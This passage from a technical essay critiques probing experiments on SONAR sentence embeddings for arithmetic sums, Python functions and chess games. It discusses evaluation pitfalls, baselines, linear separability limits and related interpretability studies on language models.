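Balancing can backfire in a similar way. Suppose the correct and wrong sums have the same average Z in the full dataset, and the split puts equal numbers of each in the training set. If the correct sums in the training set happen to have a slightly larger average Z than the wrong ones, the correct sums in the test set must have a slightly smaller one. A probe that learns "larger means correct" will then, on average, score the wrong test sums higher than the correct ones.

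Leave-one-out testing can produce even lower scores. The researcher trains a probe on all the examples except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every example. With 50 correct and 50 wrong sums, removing a correct one leaves 49 correct and 50 wrong. A classifier that always predicts the majority class will then label the removed sum "wrong". It makes the opposite mistake when a wrong sum is removed, so it scores 0%.

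Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) showed with random data, in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, that less artificial classifiers have this problem too. Logistic regression should have had an AUROC of 0.5 but averaged 0.23, because its predictions leaned towards the average label of the training examples. They correct this by also removing a random training example whose class is the opposite of the test example's, which keeps the class balance constant. Nellessen reports separate training and test scores, which suggests a single split, where this effect would be much weaker. When Austin and colleagues left out 100 of 250–300 examples at a time, even a predictor designed to exploit the imbalance reached an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 1.0 when they left out one.

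If a flawed split causes a probe to score below chance, reversing its labels will not produce a useful classifier, because the reversal depends on that split of the dataset and would not carry over to new sums.

### How precise is 76%?

Even in a sound evaluation, accuracy depends partly on which sentences end up in the test set. For n independent test sentences and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is

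√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.76 and n = 100, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 68% to 84%. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error would be about 1.4 points.

A test on 100 sentences could not distinguish an accuracy of 76% from the 75% that the size of Z alone gives in the example above, or from the 81% for linear discriminant analysis, though 76% would be far above chance. Telling 76% from 75% would take more than 7,000 test sentences, so it makes more sense to build a dataset in which size does not help.

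The formula is too optimistic if the test sentences aren't independent, for example because several share the same X and Y. Cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the same data, has a related problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* warns that applying a standard binomial test to a single cross-validated accuracy gives too many significant results, both above and below chance. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) describes a direct way to measure the error, which is to set aside half the data, cross-validate on the other half, and compare the estimate with the accuracy on the half set aside.

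### A stricter test

A better dataset would use wrong answers close to the correct ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made wrong equations by shifting the correct answer up or down by a random whole number from 1 to 10. Under the idealized assumptions, with errors of this kind, a linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, and logistic regression stays at 50%. A probe that did much better would be evidence that the encoder had already compared the stated answer with the sum, or at least recognized the correct equation.

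Right and wrong answers should also have the same number of digits. For 47 + 35, the wrong answers 79 and 85 are fine, but for 62 + 37 = 99, an answer of 102 would introduce a length cue. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by adding two single digits to get a two-digit sum and choosing wrong answers from 10 to 19. This range has a drawback for a probing study, because a sum of 10 can only have wrong answers that are too large.

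All versions of a sum, including the one with X and Y swapped, should go into the same data split. Reporting how well a simple classifier does with only the digits and length of each text would also help. Operations could be compared more fairly by reusing the same numbers, so that 47 + 35 = 82 becomes 82 − 35 = 47. If the probe still worked for addition but not for subtraction, the range of the answers would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

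If the linear probe fails, a second probe that also receives the squares and products of the vector's entries would help explain why. This probe can compute D², which is zero for correct sums and positive for all others. If it succeeded, the vector would contain the three numbers but not the result of comparing them.

### Arithmetic errors in language models

Recent studies have looked for signs of arithmetic errors in the activations of language models. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", using 700 training and 300 test examples at each level of difficulty. Linear probes on the last token separated right from wrong equations well when there was only one operation, but only at later layers than for simple facts. The wrong answers were too high as often as too low, so a linear readout of the numbers cannot easily explain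 the result. The network must have combined the numbers nonlinearly before the probe read them, but it need not have done the full calculation. For example, a product with an even factor must be even, which rules out many wrong answers.

Probe performance fell sharply with longer equations. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three. Even for single operations, the probe direction accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the main model's activations, which a PCA plot could easily miss. The figure was 17% for statements about which country a city is in.

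A model can also catch an error without doing the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave four small models short word problems with solutions that stated a sum and then repeated its result, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models had to say whether each solution was valid. When only the sum was wrong, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both the wrong solution and its correct counterpart accurately in 61% of pairs, and a variant of the model trained for mathematics did so in 99%. But when the same wrong number appeared in both places, the first model's score fell to 12%, and the others also had great difficulty.

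The models relied on attention heads, which move information between tokens, to compare the digits in the two places. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on problems with the repeated error and replaced the activations of six such heads with those from a problem where the two numbers disagreed. This made the model much better at detecting the error, while replacing six random heads did not have the same effect. All four models could complete the sums correctly every time, but a linear probe could recover the correct result only from higher layers, after the middle layers had checked whether the two numbers matched. Copying information from a high layer back to an early one greatly improved error detection. Nellessen's sentences state each answer only once, so SONAR could not have compared two copies of it.

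Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to detect a model's mistakes from its activations. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model got only about 1% of sums wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit, so they built a set of 800 sums with a mixture of right and wrong answers. They then trained one probe to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write and another to predict the true one. They flagged an error when the two predictions disagreed. Most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers.

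Sun and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the form of the probe. A linear regression probe, which predicts the digit as one weighted sum, performed poorly at every layer. In the later layers, the digits were arranged roughly in a circle, so they trained a circular probe that computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit from 0 to 9. This probe and logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit both predicted the model's output with about 92% accuracy. The error detectors either compared two decoded digits or angles or used a small neural network. Because none used a single linear threshold, the detectors' success does not show that correctness itself is linearly decodable.

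A probe for the true answer might do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on layer 5, which recovered each digit of the two input numbers with 88–100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the result there too, but they did so accurately only in deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer that the model has already computed. The detectors remained about 85% accurate on word problems whose steps the model wrote as equations. On steps in free-form text, detectors trained on a wider range of sums reached 72% at best. Probes trained on a mixture of addition and subtraction worked about as well as those trained on addition alone, in contrast to Nellessen's result for SONAR.

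Surface cues can remain even in a carefully matched dataset. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and compared them with clean versions of the same problems. Linear probes detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in five model variants, but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong (AUROC 0.47–0.53). Keeping all versions of a problem in the same data split changed the detection scores by no more than 0.003. Probes trained without off-by-one errors still detected them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

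However, a probe on the average of the token vectors reached about 0.91 even when it used the vectors from before the first layer. At that stage, each vector depends only on its own token, so the average reflects which tokens occur in the text and how often. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, magnitude and length can correlate with the label. Because SONAR also averages over tokens, the same test on its input vectors would show how much of the 76% a probe could get from the tokens alone.

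## Working and failing Python functions in SONAR

Nellessen's highest score came from short Python functions with uniform names. Some ran without error, such as those that printed "Hello World" or added an entry to a dictionary. The others failed because of a division by zero, a syntax error or a similar fault. A PCA plot of the SONAR vectors showed two clearly separate groups. A logistic regression probe correctly classified 98% of the training functions and 96% of the test functions.

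This is a surprisingly good result for a model that learned mainly by translating sentences. Nellessen assumes that SONAR was trained on a lot of code, and suggests that valid code is easier to reconstruct. However, the developers of SONAR's successor list code as an addition to the training data, so the 2023 model may have been trained on little of it. If so, a high score needs an explanation that doesn't depend on SONAR having learned Python.

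### What the characters reveal

A classifier with two simple rules might do as well as the probe. It would label a function as failing if the text contains "/ 0" or an unclosed bracket or quotation mark. These rules would catch the most obvious divisions by zero and many syntax errors. If most of the working functions print something and most of the failing ones do arithmetic, the word "print" would also be a useful clue. Nellessen does not report testing such a classifier.

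The PCA plot separates the working and failing functions cleanly into two clusters, which suggests that they differed in other ways besides the faults. Changing `10 / 2` to `10 / 0` alters only one character, which should move the vector much less than changing the function's task would.

A harder dataset would use nearly the same characters in both classes:

| Runs | Fails |
|---|---|
| `10 / (5 - 3)` | `10 / (5 - 5)` |
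| `10 / (3 - 5)` | `10 / (3 - 3)` |
| `print("10 / 0")` | `print(10 / 0)` |

In the first two rows, each digit appears equally often in each position on both sides, so a linear classifier that weighs the two digits separately can get at most three of these four expressions right. In the last row, the rule about "/ 0" misclassifies the working function. The test set should also use digits absent from training, or a classifier could memorize sequences such as "5 - 5".

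### Majority class and random labels

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the main wave of probing research to 2016–2019. Critics of this research proposed several baselines for judging a probe's score. The simplest is the accuracy from always guessing the more common class, which is 50% if half the functions fail. Nellessen does not state what proportion fail. Beating this baseline shows that the vectors helped the probe, but not which of their properties helped.

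Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a comparison with random labels. As Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, explains, a probe's accuracy depends both on what the representation encodes and on what the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a probe to predict it. A probe can do well on such a control task only by memorizing which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is

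selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the control task gives each whole function its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with new functions, so the control accuracy is about 50%. A probe with 96% accuracy would then have a selectivity of 46 points even if it only detected "/ 0".

The random labels should instead be assigned to something that recurs. Suppose the functions come from 20 templates, ten working and ten failing, and functions from the same template differ only in their strings and numbers. A researcher could give each template a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe reached 95% accuracy, its selectivity would be one percentage point, and the original 96% would show little more than that SONAR vectors distinguish the templates.

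### Fitting random labels in 1,024 dimensions

High control accuracy is plausible because a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 SONAR vectors in general position. Vectors in 1,024 dimensions are in general position if no hyperplane contains more than 1,024 of them, just as points in a plane are if no three lie on a line. If each of the 20 templates formed a tight cluster, the probe would have to fit only about 20 points.

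For larger samples, Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number is

2 · [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane give 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. The division example above has the same structure, with the two digits as coordinates.

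For 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives these shares:

| Number of training examples | Labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1,025 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,900 | 99.97% |
| 2,000 | 87% |
| 2,050 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 14% |
| 2,200 | 0.07% |

With fewer than about 1,900 functions, a linear probe could almost certainly reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, so Nellessen's 98% would be weak evidence. The probe's failure to reach 100% suggests that the dataset was larger or that a penalty on large weights restricted the probe. The test accuracy is better evidence, because a probe trained on random labels would get about half of new functions right. It shows that the embeddings of working and failing functions differ systematically, but the probe may be detecting something other than whether the code works.

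### Untrained encoders

Probes can be as accurate on an untrained encoder as on a trained one, as in one of the word-order tests above. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) cites similar findings by Zhang and Bowman (2018) and Wieting and Kiela (2019) as a reason to distrust probe accuracy. The relevant baseline for SONAR would be the same encoder with random weights.

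An idealized calculation shows how much information about individual tokens could survive averaging. Each token has a random vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, and the embedding of a function with 20 different tokens, including "0", is the average of their vectors. If the probe direction is the vector for "0", that token contributes 1/20 to the score. The dot product of two random vectors is typically about 1/√1,024 = 1/32 in size, so the other 19 tokens together contribute noise of about √19/32 times 1/20. The signal is therefore 32/√19 ≈ 7.3 times as large as the noise.

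A linear probe could therefore detect a zero reliably even if the encoder were untrained. The real encoder has 24 layers before the average, and with random weights these might scramble the input more thoroughly. If a probe on an untrained SONAR still reached 95%, learning to translate would explain very little of the 96%.

### The text-only floor and the ceiling

A text-only floor is the score of a classifier that uses only surface features, such as length, characters or short sequences of words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed such floors for published studies of language models. One of these studies trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. A classifier using only word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92–0.98, and every published score was within the margin of error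 of its floor. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, much as Nellessen's failing functions contained deliberate faults.

The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach with the full input. Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom, and measures how much of it the probe covers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The text of a simple Python function determines whether it runs, so the ceiling is 100%. The same 96% can then mean very different things:

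- With a floor of 60%, U = (96 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.9.
- With a floor of 95%, U = (96 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 0.2.

U is negative when a probe does worse than the floor. Garg found this for the Othello network mentioned earlier. A probe for disc colour was 74% accurate, but a classifier that used only who had placed each disc and ignored later flips reached 80%. With 80% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, U is −0.3.

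A small headroom also magnifies measurement error. With 100 test functions, a score of 96% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 99.8%. That puts U between 0.80 and 1.00 if the floor is 60%, but between −0.57 and 0.97 if the floor is 95%. These ranges treat the floor as exact, although researchers have to estimate it too. Braun got a p-value of 0.0075 after correcting a probe for surface differences between two sets of texts, but 0.0745 after also accounting for the uncertainty of the correction.

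A weak text classifier makes the floor too low and U too high. Garg therefore recommends a series of increasingly informative floors when there is no obvious choice. For Python functions, these could be based on length, character counts, short character sequences, and finally a parser that checks syntax without running the code. A probe that beat the parser on varied examples would be much better evidence that SONAR vectors contain information about what happens when a function runs.

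The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the network's representation had deteriorated. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while U rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.82.

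### Information and ease of access

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection to probing, which follows from the fact that a network cannot add information about its input. If X is the text, e(X) its embedding and Y the property, the data-processing inequality gives

I(Y; e(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Whether a function runs is one bit if half the functions fail, and the text contains all of it. If no two functions have exactly the same embedding, the embedding contains the whole bit as well. This would almost always be true even of an untrained encoder. A probe therefore does not measure how much information SONAR has about working code, only how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract it.

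One reply is that researchers should want to know how easily information can be extracted, as in Alain and Bengio's example of the lion. Someone who wants to use SONAR vectors to detect errors with little compute cares whether a small classifier can do it. The reply is less convincing as an account of SONAR itself, because SONAR's decoder has 24 nonlinear layers and may not need the information in linear form.

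Voita and Titov (2020) measured ease of extraction with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes one bit per label for two equally likely classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

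In this made-up example, two embeddings allow equally good predictions by the last block, but a probe learns faster from embedding A:

| Labels sent | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.15 | 90 | 0.15 | 90 |
| All | | 310 | | 445 |

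Both embeddings could give the same final accuracy, but A's shorter code shows that the property is easier to extract from A. Random labels would still need close to the original 1,000 bits.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what a representation adds to a baseline. For SONAR, one classifier could use only character sequences and another the same sequences plus the SONAR vector. The difference between their scores would measure what the vector contributes. This method can detect a contribution even if the vector alone scores below the floor. The gain still depends on the room for improvement. In Garg's simulated studies, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data became noisier, and the room for improvement fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

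Chun and colleagues measure separability without training a probe. They calculate the average number of random dimensions needed to separate two classes linearly, and treat a low number as a sign that the network has arranged the information for easy use. They applied this to language models that evaluated nested true-or-false expressions step by step. The separability of an intermediate result rose sharply just before the model wrote it down, then fell again. Probe accuracy stayed high long afterwards, so information can remain linearly decodable after it has become less clearly laid out.

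### Probes for correct code in language models

Studies of language models usually examine whether a program does what the task requires, as judged by running tests, which is a harder question than Nellessen's. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) trained probes on activations recorded while models wrote code. Later studies obtained high scores, but their baselines show that much of the signal can come from the task instead of the program.

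In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model's first attempt at a programming task would pass. The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was 0.88 across 444 tasks, of which the model solved 40%. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the activation vectors, the probe still reached 0.84.

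The original probe closes about 65% of the gap between the score from prompt length alone and a perfect score of 1. However, the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco does not report how well their difficulty or wording would predict success. A perfect score may also be unattainable. If a model writes different code each time and solves a task on half its attempts, nobody can predict a single attempt from the prompt better than by guessing.

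In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) separated problem difficulty from program quality. They had two models write up to ten programs for each problem and trained probes at the end of the prompt, at the end of the generated code, and when the model reread the program to judge it. They calculated the AUROC over all programs and again over pairs of programs for the same problem.

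| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Rereading the program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the program. The problem-only probe did no better than chance at comparing programs written for the same problem, as expected, because those programs all had the same prompt. Compared with this probe, rereading the program added nothing for Qwen3-Coder but achieved 47% of the possible improvement for gpt-oss. That gain shrank when the programming language changed between training and testing, with the same-problem AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.61.

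Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, reports an AUROC of up to 0.90 on one of the same benchmarks, and an F1 score of up to 0.96. F1 combines the share of predicted passes that are right with the share of actual passes that the probe finds, and it depends strongly on the class balance. In Campos and colleagues' data, about 80% of gpt-oss's programs for this benchmark passed, so labelling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.89. Klassert also ranked the lines of programs known to be wrong, and in the best setting the top three included a faulty line 81% of the time.

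Comparing programs for the same task controls for difficulty, but the programs can still differ in ways other than correctness. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions, and used it to choose the correct one of four programs. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, this method chose correctly for 50–56% of tasks in four models, compared with 27.5% for random choice. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only about 5% of tasks.

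That last figure may be confounded, because the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the three wrong ones were attempts by language models. A direction that detected the style of model-written code could therefore find the right answer. In another test, language models wrote all the candidates. Ranking them by the direction improved on a model's single direct attempt by 51% on average, but choosing one at random already improved on it by 32.5%.

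To isolate the faults, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept only the versions that failed the tests (*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*). They used the difference between the class means as the direction.

| Benchmark | New programs with planted faults (%) | Choosing one of four solutions (%) | Same choice, direction trained on the benchmark's own solutions (%) |
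|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3 | 19.6 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.6 | 47.6 | 52.8 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction for planted faults scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four programs. Rewriting the faulty programs to vary their surface form made almost no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent solutions. The score may be below chance because planted faults make code look unusual, so the direction detects unusual code. Such a direction would favour the models' fluent wrong attempts over the reference solution, as the probability ranking did.

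The best place to read the activations also varies. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) found that the last token worked best in two models and the last token of the code itself worked best in a third. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues found that, with one common set-up, averaging over the response beat using the last token on BigCodeBench (71–77% against 48–54%), but the last token was better on HumanEval. SONAR's encoder always averages, so it doesn't offer this choice.

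Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found sparse-autoencoder directions that reliably predicted incorrect code. A similar search in SONAR would face the same difficulty with planted faults, because a direction that separates `10 / 2` from `10 / 0` might be useless for detecting a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong answer.

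## Legal and illegal chess games in SONAR

Nellessen's last two experiments with SONAR used chess. Short sums and simple Python functions may well appear in SONAR's training data, but a randomly generated chess game almost certainly does not, so the encoder could not have memorized it.

Nellessen generated random games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and inserted illegal moves into some of them. Both kinds looked like normal notation, so a probe would ideally need the rules of chess to tell them apart, such as the rule that a pawn cannot move three squares. The PCA plot did not clearly separate the legal games from the illegal ones. A logistic regression probe did better when the games contained more illegal moves, though Nellessen does not give the accuracies. Nellessen took this as a sign that the embeddings are weakly sensitive to the rules.

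Accuracy could rise in this way even if the embeddings contained no information about the rules of chess. Suppose randomly chosen moves look slightly unusual as text, and each one shifts a game's probe score by 0.2 standard deviations. With k illegal moves and a threshold halfway between the classes, the accuracy is Φ(0.1k), which is 54% for one illegal move, 69% for five and 84% for ten. A probe that did detect broken rules, but only occasionally, would also improve with more illegal moves. The accuracy on games with a single illegal move would therefore be more informative, especially if the two classes contained the same moves. For example, "1. e4 e5" is legal, but reversing the moves to "1. e5 e4" makes the game illegal because each pawn would have to advance three squares.

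### Queens and material

Nellessen then tested whether the probes could predict facts about the board from a game's vector, including whether White still had a queen and which side was ahead in material. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Nellessen concluded that SONAR has no meaningful representation of the game state, but acknowledged that linear probes could have missed a non-linear one.

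These facts are a sensible test for a linear board representation. Suppose a vector had one coordinate for every combination of piece and square, equal to 1 if the piece was there and 0 if not. The number of white queens would be the sum of 64 coordinates. The material balance would be a weighted sum, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and negative weights for Black's pieces. A linear probe could compute both from such a vector, so its failure here is evidence against a clean linear representation of the whole board.

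But accuracy is an insensitive measure when one answer is much more common. Suppose that White still has a queen in 90% of games, and that the probe's scores for games with and without the queen are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart. The AUROC is then 0.76, well above guessing. Yet even the best threshold gives an accuracy of only 90.1%, compared with 90% for always answering "yes". Nellessen reports only accuracies, which could hide a signal of this size.

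### What a failed probe can mean

A failed probe shows that one type of classifier, trained on one set of labelled examples, could not predict a property. The vector may lack the information, or may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. It is also possible that the labels don't match how the model represents the information, or that the probe had too few training examples.

The effect of sample size is easiest to calculate for a difference-of-means probe. If the d entries of a vector vary independently and equally within each class, then

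accuracy ≈ Φ( (D/2) · D / √(D² + 2d/n) )

where n is the number of training examples per class and D is the distance between the class means, in within-class standard deviations. For SONAR's 1,024 entries, the formula gives:

| Training examples per class | Strong signal (D = 2) | Weak signal (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 60% |

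With a few hundred games, a weak signal would be almost impossible to distinguish from guessing. The problem may be less severe in practice, because real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions. Nellessen does not state how many games the study used. Training the probe on larger samples would show whether its accuracy was still rising.

### Why a line cannot separate an exclusive-or

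More data does not help if the label depends on a combination of features that no weighted sum can express. Chess has simple examples of this:

| Opening | 2. Bc4 | 2. Bf4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 e6 | Legal | Illegal |
| 1. d4 e6 | Illegal | Legal |

White's first move is e4 or d4, and the second is Bc4 or Bf4. Moving the e-pawn opens a path for the bishop that can reach c4, and moving the d-pawn opens one for the bishop that can reach f4, so the game's legality depends on both moves together. Let a be 1 if the first move is d4 and 0 if it is e4, and let b be 1 if the second is Bf4 and 0 if it is Bc4. The game is illegal exactly when the exclusive-or of a and b is 1, meaning that a and b differ.

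A linear probe on these two features has the score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Whatever the weights,

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c

To classify all four games correctly, the probe would have to give positive scores to the two illegal games and zero or negative scores to the two legal ones. The right-hand sum would then be positive and the left-hand sum would not, so they could not be equal as the equation requires. A probe can classify three of the four games correctly with the score a + b − 0.5, which is wrong only for (1, 1).

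A trained probe can do even worse. If all four games are equally common, the legal and illegal games have the same mean, so logistic regression leaves both weights at zero, just as it did for sums with balanced errors. The probe would score 50%, although a and b together determine the answer. Adding their product as a third feature solves the problem, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are equal. A small neural network can learn this combination, but a linear probe can succeed only if the encoder has already computed something equivalent.

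### Black and white, mine and yours

In a well-known case from the board game Othello, an exclusive-or hid a linear representation. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a row between the new disc and another of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of squares. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this result, because the rate was only 0.02% for a model trained on no games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

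Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the error of non-linear probes fell to 1.7%. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares. The best linear probe did only slightly better. Non-linear probes on an untrained network were still wrong on more than 25% of squares, so their low error on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from the list of moves. The trained model seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

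In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels, as mentioned earlier, from "black" and "white" to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours". The best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that non-linear probes reached with the "black" and "white" labels.

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or with whose turn it is:

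| Is it White's turn? | Does the disc belong to the player to move? | Is the disc black? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

A disc is black exactly when the first two answers differ. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggests that the earlier non-linear probes extracted these two features and combined them. The clue was a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, but to the opposite colours on even moves. A linear probe trained only on positions where the same player was about to move could read the colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on positions where the other player was about to move, after reversing its answers.

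A linear probe can also decode whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model and predicted the next player with more than 99% accuracy. Counting moves is not quite enough to do this, because a player with no legal move has to pass. The first two columns of the table are therefore linearly decodable, but the third is not.

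Other studies support the finding. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes with the new labels rose from 90.8% to 99.5% across a model's layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

Garg's reanalysis of the original network makes the result more convincing. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the simple classifier that ignores flips was right on 81% of squares, while a linear probe was right on 99%. The network must therefore represent the effect of flips. The reanalysis also shows how small samples can reduce a probe's accuracy. A non-linear probe for black and white reached only 89% with about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original study.

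Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula.

The same kind of mismatch could have affected Nellessen's probes if some games ended with White to move and others with Black. This seems less likely in SONAR, because translating or rebuilding a game does not require taking either player's point of view. Training and testing the probes only on games with the same player to move would show whether the mismatch affected them.

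### Language models trained on chess

Linear probes can read the board accurately from language models trained on chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in 16 million games played by people online. The models were never given a board or a list of rules, but 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games they played, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not just repeating known games.

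Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square to classify it as empty or as one of 12 kinds of piece. Following the Othello result, the labels marked each piece as the player's own or the opponent's. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen and tested them on another 10,000.

| | 8 layers, trained | 8 layers, random weights | 16 layers, trained | 16 layers, random weights |
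|---|---|---|---|---|
| All squares (accuracy, %) | 99.1 | 75.0 | 99.6 | 74.7 |
| Player's own queen (F1) | 0.992 | 0.569 | 0.998 | 0.570 |
| Opponent's queen (F1) | 0.986 | 0.573 | 0.986 | 0.576 |

Probes on untrained models reach 75% because many squares are easy to predict. The gap between trained and untrained models is larger for the queen scores, which are closer to what Nellessen was testing. Karvonen also used the probe directions to delete pieces from the models' internal boards, which changed the moves the models made.

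A later study shows that sparse autoencoders can miss information that linear probes find in the same vectors. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used both methods to reconstruct the board. The probes achieved an F1 score of 0.98 for chess and 0.99 for Othello. The best sparse autoencoders, out of more than 500 for each game, reached 0.85 and 0.95.

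### Why SONAR is at a disadvantage

The contrast with SONAR is large, but the comparison is unequal. Karvonen's models were trained almost entirely on chess, and representing the position helps them predict the next move. SONAR was trained mainly on translations, and it can copy "Nf3" without encoding where the knight was.

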